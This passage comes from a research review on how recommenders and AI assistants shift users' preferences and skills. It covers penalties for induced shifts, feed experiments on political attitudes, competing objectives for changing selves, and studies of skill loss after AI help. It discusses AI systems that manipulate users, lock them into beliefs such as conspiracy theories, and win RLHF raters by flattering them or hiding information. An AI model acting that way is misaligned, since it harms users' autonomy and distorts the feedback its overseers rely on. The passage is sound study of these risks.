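| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, long-horizon training produces the most engagement, but the users' earlier selves would have found the content worthless or worse. The penalty raises the sum from 6.33 to 16.05 and reduces engagement by about 30%. Engagement is only about 8% lower than with the unpenalized myopic recommender. For many companies this is the relevant comparison, because most deployed recommenders still optimize engagement myopically, as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2024.

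Training maximized the sum that reached 16.05, so the high score shows that the optimization worked and that the penalty kept users closer to the two safe shifts. It is not independent evidence that users were better off. The simulation also guaranteed a conflict between engagement and the safe shifts, because its designers put the most rewarding region far from where users started. They acknowledge this and add that not every real setting has to have this property.

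A real company couldn't train on its users this freely and wouldn't know their true preferences, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the long-horizon training using only the learned user model. When they tested the resulting policies on the actual simulated users, the penalized policy scored 15.52 on the sum, nearly as high as before, and the unpenalized one scored 3.36. The result is encouraging for this part of the method.

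The learned model did less well at evaluating policies. It estimated the unpenalized policy's score at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, and its score by the random-feed preferences at +1.48, when the true figure was −1.83. It still ranked the penalized policies well above the unpenalized ones, which is the result Carroll and colleagues emphasize. But its largest errors made the harmful policies look better than they were. A company that set a minimum acceptable score, instead of comparing two candidates, could approve a policy that it should reject.

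The training data also helped. Half of it came from a recommender that showed an evenly mixed slate 80% of the time, and the other half from one that picked slates at random from a fixed set. Both resemble the random feed whose effects the model later had to predict. A large platform's records come mostly from recommenders that target each user closely, so predicting the effects of a random feed from them would require much more extrapolation.

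### Whether choices reveal preferences

Different preferences can produce the same choices. Suppose a user picks jazz over rock 73% of the time. In the logit model, $\beta$ times the difference in value is then 1, so the difference could be 1 with a $\beta$ of 1, or 0.25 with a $\beta$ of 4. Later she picks jazz 98% of the time. Her liking for jazz may have quadrupled, or it may be unchanged and she may be choosing more consistently, which corresponds to a higher $\beta$. Her choices alone can't distinguish these explanations. The method distinguishes them by assuming how $\beta$ behaves, and in the simulation $\beta$ is what makes some preferences more profitable than others.

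Carroll and colleagues regard some assumption of this kind as almost unavoidable. Existing algorithms can learn hidden states and the choice rule together, but the best-known one requires linear dynamics and a known number of hidden dimensions, and real users are unlikely to meet either condition. When the researchers gave their method a moderately wrong choice model, its estimates remained good, but larger errors in the choice model made them worse. The wrong model also predicted users' picks less accurately. A company could notice this in its own data, but that check can't distinguish between two accounts of the user that predict the same picks.

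Users may also respond to recommendations in ways that make the logit model's estimates of their preferences wrong. In the opinion model of *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), some people deliberately ignore recommendations to keep their innate preferences from drifting. A choice model that omits this behavior would count a skipped video as evidence of dislike, even though the user may have skipped it because she likes such videos more than she wants to. *SimUSER* (2025) illustrates another process, in which people come to like what they see often. Language models simulated 50 users whose feed contained only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages the simulated users tended to rate those genres higher than others. The models may only be reproducing what people have written about this effect, and the paper calls for further validation. The 2022 method is meant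 to learn whichever process applies, but it was tested only on the one adapted from Bernheim and colleagues.

Real logs show that people's behavior changes. *MEMOIR* (2026) measures drift in Amazon reviews by how much the mix of product categories changes from one period to the next, how much a user's average rating varies, and what share of the items is new to the user. New parents would score high on at least two of these measures whatever Amazon recommended, so they don't show how much of the drift the recommender caused.

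Preference shifts are hard to attribute, partly because the system is learning while the user changes. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) points out that a recommender's data can become unbalanced even if nobody's preferences change. A site that never shows opera will have no record of anyone choosing opera. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a field experiment on celebrity content, adds that altering a user's feed gives the platform new evidence about her. If she watches something it had never shown her before, the platform updates its estimate of her taste and changes her later feed. In the logs this looks like a shift in preferences, though she may have liked such things all along.

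Random variation in what users see can help separate these causes. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) estimates how Netflix viewers choose, using exploration experiments in which the recommender departs from its usual ranking. Its model lets tastes depend on what viewers have already watched, which brings it close to a preference-dynamics model fitted to real people. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) argues that many platforms don't need a special experiment, because their systems already select content partly at random. The platforms would only have to record a little more about each interaction.

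However, even a clean experiment on behavior does not reveal people's preferences. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports on an improvement to Netflix's recommender that covered 8.5 million users. The improvement shifted plays from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles, and people watched more and relied more on recommendations. They may have acquired new tastes or found titles they would always have enjoyed.

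### Random feeds and welcome changes

How well the penalty works depends on the choice of safe shifts. A random feed still influences people, because it shows them whatever the catalog contains. In the simulation, content is spread evenly around the circle, so a random slate favors no direction. But if 70% of a video site's uploads are angry political commentary, 70% of a random feed will be too, and "natural" preferences will include the effects of that commentary. Most users would also find a random feed dull and leave. The simulated users couldn't leave, because they had to pick something from every slate.

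The two safe shifts can also conflict. In the simulation, the user should stay near 130° under one, while a move toward 80° is acceptable under the other. Carroll and colleagues describe adding them as a way to hedge between imperfect standards. They say they aim to make explicit that the value of an induced shift should not be zero, whereas ordinary objectives assume it is.

This hedge also penalizes welcome changes. For example, a listener's preferences might point to 130°, which stands for folk music, and would have stayed there under either safe shift. A recommender introduces her to jazz at 190°, and she comes to love it. Each jazz track now scores 1 by her current preferences and 0.5 by her preferences under each safe shift, for a total of 2, whereas folk tracks would have kept scoring 3 if her preferences hadn't changed. The total would also be 2 if 190° stood for gambling streams,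 because the method has no term for whether she is glad of the change. And because every preference has a length of 1, the method can't represent someone who enjoys music more than she used to.

Carroll and colleagues accept this limitation. Their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, and they want a large departure from it to prompt further investigation. The method seems reasonable for flagging policies, since a person can review a flagged policy and clear it. But when the method is part of a training objective, no one does that review, and the recommender learns to avoid jazz.

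### How far real feeds move people

Whether predicting and penalizing preference shifts is worthwhile depends partly on how large real shifts are. In recent experiments, researchers altered people's real feeds and surveyed their political attitudes. These attitudes differ from tastes in content, but they are part of the user state, and surveys can measure them without a choice model.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to rerank the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. The extension moved posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes far down the feed for some participants and inserted more of them for others. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, extended the technique to Facebook, Reddit and X,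 with 9,386 people over six months. They tried five rankings, including ones that promoted constructive posts or added news from reliable outlets. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, paid 4,965 people in 2023 to use either X's own algorithmic feed or its chronological one for about seven weeks, rather than altering the ranking with an extension.

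| Experiment | Change to the feed | Average effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts pushed down | 2.1 points warmer toward the other party, on a scale of 100 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts added | 2.5 points colder toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings, pooled | Gap in warmth between own and other party 1.5 points smaller |
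| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched on | 0.12 standard deviations toward conservative views on policy and current news |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithm switched off | No significant effect |

These effects are small. A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. The effect on the broader hostility index that Stray and colleagues chose in advance was 0.027 standard deviations, which would move the same person to the 51st percentile. The effects look larger compared with the trend in society. The gap in warmth between the parties has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so a 1.5-point change offsets about two and a half years of growth. Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram, which replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one or removed reshared posts, found no effect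 on political attitudes.

There is little evidence on whether small shifts add up over years, though it would matter a great deal if they did. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people the day after the experiment ended, so they don't know how long the warmth lasted. Hostile posts made people angrier and sadder in surveys inside the feed, but not in the final survey. Stray and colleagues found a similar-sized effect after six months, and they suspect it had leveled off, since users tend to adjust to a new ranking within about three months. However, they could alter feeds only on desktop computers, and most people scroll on their phones.

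Averages may also hide larger shifts in a few people. Williams and colleagues' chatbot targeted the 2% of simulated users who rewarded it for bad behavior, and an effect in so small a group would barely move a population average. Gauthier and colleagues found signs that Republicans and independents accounted for most of the movement, but their sample was too small to test this reliably. Small effects also make the penalty hard to apply in practice. Stray and colleagues needed thousands of people to detect theirs, so an estimate of how far a recommender has moved any one person would be mostly noise. Comparing whole populations under two policies looks much more feasible than penalizing shifts user by user.

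The experiments offer some reassurance about lost engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, although they also reported somewhat worse experiences. None of the rankings tested used a shift penalty, so the results don't show how much engagement would fall with one, but they give no reason to expect the simulation's 30% loss.

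The asymmetry that Gauthier and colleagues found affects the choice of baseline. People who had switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing posts from those accounts in a chronological feed. Conservative accounts supplied 60% more of the posts in their chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched. Turning the algorithm off therefore doesn't return people to the state they would have been in without it. People had chosen their original feeds themselves, so unmeasured differences between the two groups may explain part of the asymmetry. If a company moved its current users to a random feed and treated the result as natural, its baseline would include its own past influence. The backward estimate of initial preferences is meant to correct for this, but it goes back only as far as the company's records.

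Stray and colleagues set out to change people's attitudes and succeeded slightly. The change they produced departs from a safe shift, whether the baseline is a random feed or the participants' initial attitudes. So does the extra hostility that Piccardi and colleagues induced, which is a change in the opposite direction. To prefer one change to the other, someone has to judge which attitudes are better, and Stray and colleagues acknowledge that designing a feed to shift attitudes raises serious ethical and political questions.

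## Which of a user's changing preferences should count

The 2022 penalty combined several standards as a hedge and left open which of them was right. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues addressed that question by comparing eight ways to decide whose judgment counts when a person's earlier and later selves disagree. A "self" here is the person while holding one set of preferences.

Changing preferences don't always conflict. A listener may move from folk to jazz and want, both before and after, to hear whatever she likes at the time. One policy then suits both selves. The hard cases are the normatively ambiguous ones, in which

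$$\nexists\,\pi\;\text{ such that }\;\pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\text{ for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

No single policy is best by every set of preferences the user could come to hold. The set $\Theta$ consists of all preferences that some policy could produce, even if nobody would want to deploy that policy.

### Eight candidate objectives

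In the table, $R_\theta(t)$ is the score that a person with preferences $\theta$ gives to step $t$. The user's preferences are $\theta_0$ at the start and $\theta_T$ at the end, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Except in the last row, the system maximizes the expected value of the formula.

| Objective | Formula | Intuition | A case that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
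| Real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$ | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | $\sum_t R_{\theta_T}(t)$ | People judge best in hindsight | Bob again, even with a horizon of one step |
| Initial | $\sum_t R_{\theta_0}(t)$ | A system gains nothing by creating preferences that never enter its score | Derek the poet, below |
| Natural shifts | $\sum_t\sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}})\,R_\theta(t)$ | A user's standards may develop as they would have without the system | Derek, and the clickbait site |
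| Constrained real-time | $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(t)$, using only policies that leave the course of preferences as it would be under $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | Rule out influence first, then serve the moment | Diana's trainer can do nothing |
| Myopic | $R_{\theta_t}(t)$, one step at a time | A system that ignores the future can't plan to change anyone | The clickbait site |
| Privileged | $\sum_t R_{\theta^*}(t)$ | One set of preferences, $\theta^*$, is the right one | Someone must choose $\theta^*$, and Derek shows that a sensible choice can backfire |
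| ParetoUD | No sum; an efficient policy among those that no self ranks below $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ | No self should be worse off because the system exists | Bob and Diana, for whom only doing nothing qualifies |

Maximizing real-time reward can also override a preference that all of a user's selves share. Carroll and colleagues construct a user with two states of mind, plain and elated. When plain, she gives a reward of 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it acts. When elated, she gives 25 and 20. Acting makes or keeps her elated, and doing nothing returns her to the plain state. She prefers inaction by 5 points in either state, yet over ten steps inaction earns 50, while acting nine times and then stopping earns 185. Defending the second plan on the grounds that it is better to be elated assumes that the two selves use the same scale, which philosophers and economists dispute.

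Final reward removes even the early loss that Bob's objection caused. If the system has one step and shows him a conspiracy theory, he ends up a believer and scores that step at +100. If the system does nothing, he scores the step at +10. Carroll and colleagues think RLHF resembles final reward because raters compare answers after reading them. A rater can therefore prefer an answer because it flatters them, sounds authoritative or hides information. This comparison treats each word as a step. If a whole answer is one step, RLHF looks like myopic reward. A developer who uses RLHF may therefore be using either objective without having chosen it.

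Training on a myopic objective can also lead a system to optimize for the long run. Suppose a recommender picks one video at a time, choosing the one it expects will keep the viewer watching longest in that session. Its nominal horizon is one step. But its predictions are based on sessions that its earlier versions produced, and each new version picks whatever led to the longest sessions. Repeating this amounts to policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. Carroll and colleagues argue that with accurate enough estimates, the process converges on the policy with the highest long-run watch time.

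Natural-shifts reward and constrained real-time reward can both keep an assistant from making changes that the user might welcome. Without her trainer, Diana would have stayed tired on the couch, so natural-shifts reward evaluates every nudge by her tired preferences and gives it −100. A therapy client who wants to become less fearful would have the same problem. Constrained real-time reward is stricter, because it requires every possible course of the user's preferences to be exactly as likely as it would be under inaction. A tutor that made one pupil slightly more likely to enjoy algebra would break the constraint.

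Privileged reward would work if designers knew the right $\theta^*$. A common proposal is to use what people would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution. It helps if Alice relaxes about food because she has learned that her health is better than she feared, but not if her values have changed through drift, choice or a transforming experience, since the new values are no better informed than the old. Carroll and colleagues also object that to recover someone's ideal preferences from her behavior, designers would need to know how her behavior departs from them, which earlier work has shown they generally can't learn from the behavior alone.

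### The poet who dislikes being one

Carroll and colleagues adapted their example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he is averse to that life.

Suppose encouragement in one year makes Derek a poet in the next, and he returns to his old job and ambition once the encouragement stops. Derek rates a year of poetry +10 while he has his old ambition, but −10 once he is a poet, the figure Carroll and colleagues use. He rates an ordinary year 0 in either case. Over 11 years, constant encouragement produces one ordinary year and then ten as a poet.

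Those ten years are worth +100 by Derek's initial preferences but −100 by the preferences he has while living through them. An assistant that maximizes initial reward counts only the first figure, so it will make him a poet and keep him one. His unhappiness is a side effect of the poetry that the objective rewards. The assistant would act no differently if Derek the poet scored each year −1,000 instead of −10, which is why Carroll and colleagues say that this objective can be arbitrarily bad by real-time reward.

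Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have stayed ambitious without the assistant. Privileged reward also has this result if the designers choose his ambition as $\theta^*$. Under final reward, however, the assistant encourages him until the last year and then stops, so that he leaves poetry, recovers his ambition and looks back with approval on ten years that he disliked at the time.

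The assistant leaves him alone under real-time reward, the constrained version and ParetoUD. Carroll and colleagues consider this the acceptable outcome, but that is debatable, because some people would accept an unhappy life in order to write and would resent an assistant that kept quiet to protect their mood.

If the assistant relearned Derek's preferences each year and planned by the latest version, he would be a poet every other year, which neither his ambitious self nor his unhappy self would have chosen. The assistant would encourage him while he is ambitious, stop once he is an unhappy poet, and start again when the ambition returns.

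### Lock-in, and why retraining may not undo it

Scoring the system by Derek's initial preferences leads it to move him away from them. The opposite danger is reward lock-in, in which a system holds a person to old preferences. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he wants, the best policy under his initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him again if he stops believing them.

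Carroll and colleagues also imagine a cooking game with lock-in, where a person and a robot earn points for finished dishes. The person can carry onions or plates, and carrying either makes her like it more. A number between 0 and 1 measures how strongly she prefers onions, and each onion she delivers moves it halfway to 1. She starts at 0, caring only about plates, and is about to drop an onion into a pot because it is on her way and would help the score. Delivering it would raise her preference to 0.5. A robot that maximizes her initial preferences has reason to block her, because the change might lead her to spend her time on onions, which earn her no bonus under those preferences.

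Retraining the reward model on fresh feedback may not correct for the system's influence, because the feedback comes from a user the system has already been influencing. Suppose a user in Bob's position has a 10% chance each month of losing his belief in conspiracies. Without the system's influence, he has about a 72% chance of losing it within a year. If the system restores his belief each time before the next monthly retraining, he will give feedback as a believer all twelve times, and the developers will conclude that his preferences are stable. Retraining helps only if it happens while his views have changed, or if the developers also know what he would have wanted without the system.

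How people are asked what they want can affect their answers. Kanwal and Tran review research in which stated preferences depended on the wording and order of questions and on whether people chose, rated or priced the options. A survey used for retraining may therefore help preserve the current service if it presents that service as normal. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the worry to whole populations, arguing that a system that holds people strongly to their past preferences becomes increasingly misaligned as conditions change.

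### Influence that every self would accept

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow some influence without settling which influence is legitimate. Let $EU_\theta(\pi)$ be the expected total score of policy $\pi$ by preferences $\theta$. A policy is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

$$EU_\theta(\pi)\ge EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}})\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta.$$

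Every self must find the policy at least as good as having no system. Doing nothing always meets this condition, so a second condition, Pareto efficiency, rules out a policy if another that meets the first condition is at least as good for every self and better for at least one.

The example given of success is Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. An AI system can persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor's future cook self would prefer cooking and the future teacher self would prefer teaching, so the case is normatively ambiguous. But all of Taylor's selves, including the stuck one, agree that staying stuck is worst. The objective therefore allows persuasion toward either career, while doing nothing fails on efficiency. The objective doesn't determine which career is better, but it also doesn't require comparing how strongly different selves feel.

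If even one self strictly prefers doing nothing to every alternative, then only doing nothing passes, because that self can veto everything else. Ordinary Bob rates each conspiracy theory he is shown 110 points worse than doing nothing, so any policy that might show him one fails. Tired Diana also vetoes every nudge, and Derek the poet vetoes encouragement.

Selves that a user may never become can also veto an action. Suppose the system could instead give Bob a lesson in checking sources. Ordinary Bob scores the lesson at +20 and doing nothing at +10. Bob the conspiracy theorist would score the lesson at −150 and doing nothing at −100. The lesson is ruled out, even though the only objection comes from a self Bob could become only if the system showed him conspiracies. A system with more ways of changing people could create more such selves, so it is allowed to do less. An open-ended chatbot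 would probably be allowed to do very little.

### Parfit, Paul and Pettigrew on changing selves

Philosophers had already asked which preferences should count when a person chooses for herself. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) contrasts the self-interest theory, on which it is rational for a person to do what is best for her life as a whole, with the present-aim theory, on which it is rational to do what best serves her aims now. According to *Parfit's P*, an essay on the book, he thought that most people had believed the self-interest theory for over two thousand years. He preferred a "critical" present-aim theory, in which a person's aims are open to rational criticism.

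Carroll and colleagues point out that the present-aim theory suggests a designer should optimize the user's initial reward, perhaps recalculated at every step. Such recalculation made Derek a poet every other year. The theory also concerns a person's own choices, whereas an assistant can change the aims it will serve next.

Parfit's treatment of past desires is more directly useful because it distinguishes desires that are conditional on their own persistence from those that are not. Someone who plans to swim tonight usually wants to swim only if she still feels like it then. Alice's request wasn't conditional in this way, because she asked the assistant to refuse her *future* requests. A designer could have the assistant ask users which kind of desire they are expressing. This wouldn't settle whether early Alice has the right to bind later Alice, but it would separate her request from the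 many ordinary ones that lapse when the desire does.

L. A. Paul's book *Transformative Experience* (2014) raises a difficulty with asking people in advance what they will value. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Transformative Experience* gives the example of durian, a strong-smelling fruit. People can't learn from a description what it will taste like to them or how much they will value it. Becoming a parent also changes what a person cares about. Paul argues that people facing such choices can't simply work out which option they will value more, because they don't know what the experience will be like or what they will care about afterwards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* names Edna Ullmann-Margalit as a forerunner. She held that big decisions can't be rationally assessed because they tend to transform the person making them.

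On this view, a designer shouldn't put much trust in Derek's own forecast of life as a poet. An assistant with records of thousands of people who made the same choice might know more about it than he does. Paul would object that a choice made from statistics about other people isn't authentically one's own. Even with that knowledge, it may also be unclear which of Derek's preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every preference he could have and how he would come to have it, and still find no clear answer.

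Richard Pettigrew thinks a rational answer is available. Pettigrew (2017), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, treats the person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves, and combines their values in a weighted average:

$$U(a)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,U_i(a),\qquad\sum_i\alpha_i=1.$$

Here $U_i(a)$ is the value that self $i$ gives to option $a$, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight given to that self. In the blog post *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, the current self decides on behalf of all the selves and may give its own values a little more weight. Future selves' values should count because those selves will live with the result, and past selves' values may also count because of the sacrifices those selves made.

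This gives a designer a quantity to compute. If ambitious Derek has weight $\alpha$ and Derek the poet has weight $1-\alpha$, ten years of poetry are worth $100\alpha-100(1-\alpha)$, so the assistant should encourage him if $\alpha$ is above one half. But someone has to set $\alpha$, and Carroll and colleagues warn that reasonable weights can produce inconsistent plans if the person resets them at each decision. If the current self always gets 0.6, ambitious Derek values the ten years at +20 and starts, then Derek the poet values them at −20 and stops, and the alternation returns. Carroll and colleagues also doubt that weights and values are separable. When ordinary Bob scores conspiracies at −100, he may already be expressing how little he wants his converted self to count.

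A more serious problem for AI is that the average takes the selves as given, while an assistant can partly choose which selves will exist. It could turn Bob into a contented conspiracy theorist whose future selves outweigh his present one. Pettigrew's later work on nudges (small changes in how someone presents a choice) offers some protection. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people judge themselves better off afterward. A successful manipulation would pass that test, so Pettigrew suggested that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of his test. Pettigrew's version seems less restrictive in one respect. It requires approval only from the selves who exist before and after the nudge, so Bob's lesson in checking sources would pass.

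### Is this an impossibility theorem?

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for handling changing preferences on five small examples, and mark each resulting policy as acceptable, unacceptable or hard to judge. They say that the marks are their own normative judgments and that readers may object. A ninth objective could do better, since they don't prove an impossibility result like Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting, which shows that no method of combining people's rankings can meet all of a few stated conditions.

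The examples also test some faults more severely than others. Constrained real-time reward and ParetoUD are not marked "unacceptable" in any of the five, and the objection to them is that they usually recommend doing nothing. Doing nothing is tolerable in most of the examples. Including tutors and therapists would have shown what users lose when an assistant does nothing.

Carroll and colleagues come closest to a general result by comparing Bob and Diana, who have identical payoffs. If it is wrong to convert Bob and right to nudge Diana, then no objective that depends only on payoffs and transitions can be right about both. The argument is sound, but it needs both moral judgments and doesn't rule out objectives that use more information. Carroll and colleagues concede that it also depends on an incomplete description of the two cases. For example, their reward functions can't directly score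 a change from one set of preferences to another, so they can't represent any objection Bob has to the conversion itself.

One kind of extra information is how the change came about. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) points out that the model of Carroll and colleagues resembles a reward machine, a device that makes reward depend on the order of past events. In the paper's example, the device gives a reward only if dessert comes after the main course. In principle, a similar device could count a user's new preferences only if she reached them without deception, but it is difficult to find out whether she did. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), which studies people whose moral judgments shift over time, distinguishes legitimate changes, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. Some participants' judgments drifted gradually, perhaps because they were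 working out what they thought, or perhaps because they had stopped weighing all the information. The right response depends on which it was.

Kanwal and Tran would instead judge the path that preferences take, and want it to be coherent, grounded in good evidence, protected from manipulation, empowering for the user and endorsed by her on reflection. This describes Bob's problem better than any of the eight formulas does. But it replaces one choice with several, because designers must still decide how much each quality matters when these conflict, such as when a user endorses on reflection a belief that the evidence doesn't support.

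Carroll and colleagues describe themselves as cautiously optimistic, and suggest that AI assistants could make acceptable trade-offs between a user's changing preferences. They compare this to how people help friends, pupils and children whose preferences are changing, often acceptably and without any theory of what is optimal, and to how societies run elections despite Arrow's theorem. The comparison seems fair as evidence that a single optimum isn't necessary. It is less useful for designing an assistant, since a friend usually knows the person well and hears about it when the help goes wrong. An assistant that makes the same trade-off for millions of users would need some other source of correction, and satisfaction ratings are a poor one if the system can change what satisfies people.

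## What experiments show about skill after AI help

Skill is easier to measure than preference, because researchers can take the assistant away and test the person. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model of skill and delegation to data from people, but recent experiments provide the kind of results a realistic model would have to reproduce.

A single "skill" term in an objective would merge three effects. A person may never acquire a skill because the assistant does the work that would have taught it to her. She may lose a skill she already had. Or she may still be able to do a task but give up on it sooner. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates skills that are still forming from skills already held, and applies this distinction to a person in a particular field, so a professional programmer is a learner again when she starts using an unfamiliar library.

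### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio. A randomly chosen half had a chat assistant that could see their code and write a full solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

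The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the AI group did worse than about 77% of those without AI. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could be chance. Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program, though, and nobody with AI did. The quiz gap was widest on debugging questions. People without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them unaided, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned.

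Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
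| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |

People who worked without AI averaged about two thirds, so half of those in the table learned roughly as much or more. But the groups are tiny, and the 86% comes from two people. Participants also chose how to use the assistant, so the programmers who asked about concepts may be the ones who would have learned most anyway. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, says that this part of the analysis does not establish cause. Still, it gives some reason to doubt a model in which only the amount of delegated work matters, because the two people with the highest scores had the assistant write their code, as the delegators did, and then asked questions about it.

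The assistant in this experiment was a chatbot, and some people spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for it. Shen and Tamkin suspect, but did not test, that composing a question teaches something and that people would learn even less from coding agents that don't need such questions.

### Tutors that withhold the answer

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tried two kinds of assistant in high-school mathematics. The experiment involved nearly 1,000 students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*. During practice sessions, one group used GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A control group had only traditional resources such as the textbook. All of them then sat an exam without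 any help. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the results relative to the control group:

| | Practice | Exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | No clear difference |

Students did best in practice with GPT Tutor, second best with GPT Base and worst with only the textbook, so a developer who looked only at practice would rank the three in that order. On the exam, students who had only the textbook did about as well as those who had used GPT Tutor and better than those who had used GPT Base. Withholding answers, as GPT Tutor did, largely removed the harm to exam scores, but GPT Tutor's large gain in practice did not carry over to the exam.

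Other researchers have found that AI help improves learning, and their results differ partly because of what they compared it with. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who received AI-written help with mathematics problems showed a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who had no help. Students who get stuck without help may learn very little, so no help is an easy standard to beat.

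*Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI tutor with worked solutions. More than 6,000 pupils in grades 6 to 8, in and around Chattanooga, Tennessee, spent one class period on a practice platform with videos, exercises and immediate feedback. After a mistake, half of them saw a worked solution. The other half had an AI tutor that guided them through the problem in steps and was designed to avoid giving direct answers. A random half of the pupils also had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. About a week later, the pupils took a four-question test, with two questions on material they had practiced and two on material they had not.

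Among pupils without the tutor, the three-in-a-row rule raised the share who achieved such a streak by 28.7 percentage points but had no detectable effect on their scores a week later. Success during practice can therefore overstate learning even without AI.

Oreopoulos and colleagues had predicted that the tutor would work better combined with the rule, because pupils who can't move on have a reason to understand their mistakes. Under the rule, pupils with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right after a mistake, though they took nearly three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. On the later test, 40.2% of them correctly answered the question on the first practiced exercise, compared with 37.0% of those who had seen worked solutions. The two groups did equally well on the matching question about unpracticed material, which suggests that what pupils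 learned from the tutor was specific to the material they had practiced.

That gain is about three quarters of what practice alone added on the same exercise, but it rests on one question. The p-value is 0.065, so a gap this large would appear by chance about one time in 15 if the tutor made no difference. The results for the whole test were too imprecise to confirm the prediction. The tutor also slowed pupils down, and they reached fewer of the later exercises. An objective that rewards learning per problem would favor this tutor more than would an objective that rewards learning per lesson.

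### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured whether people kept trying once the help was gone, which none of the experiments above did. It reports three randomized trials with 1,222 American adults. In each trial, one group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so typing "answer?" was enough to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and skips and wrong answers did not affect their pay. Each session took about 15 minutes.

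| Trial | People analyzed | Solved (after AI / control) | Skipped (after AI / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The gaps in solving were 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in skip rate in the second trial.

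The first trial probably overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group could meet that threshold by copying answers. The rule removed about 26% of the control group and 3% of the AI group, so it left more weak solvers in the AI group. The second trial instead based exclusions on a pretest taken without AI. The two groups then lost similar shares, so its gap in solving of 6 percentage points is a better estimate for fractions than the first trial's 17.

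A skipped problem also counts as unsolved, so the two measures overlap. We can separate them by writing

$$P(\text{solved})=P(\text{attempted})\times P(\text{solved}\mid\text{attempted}).$$

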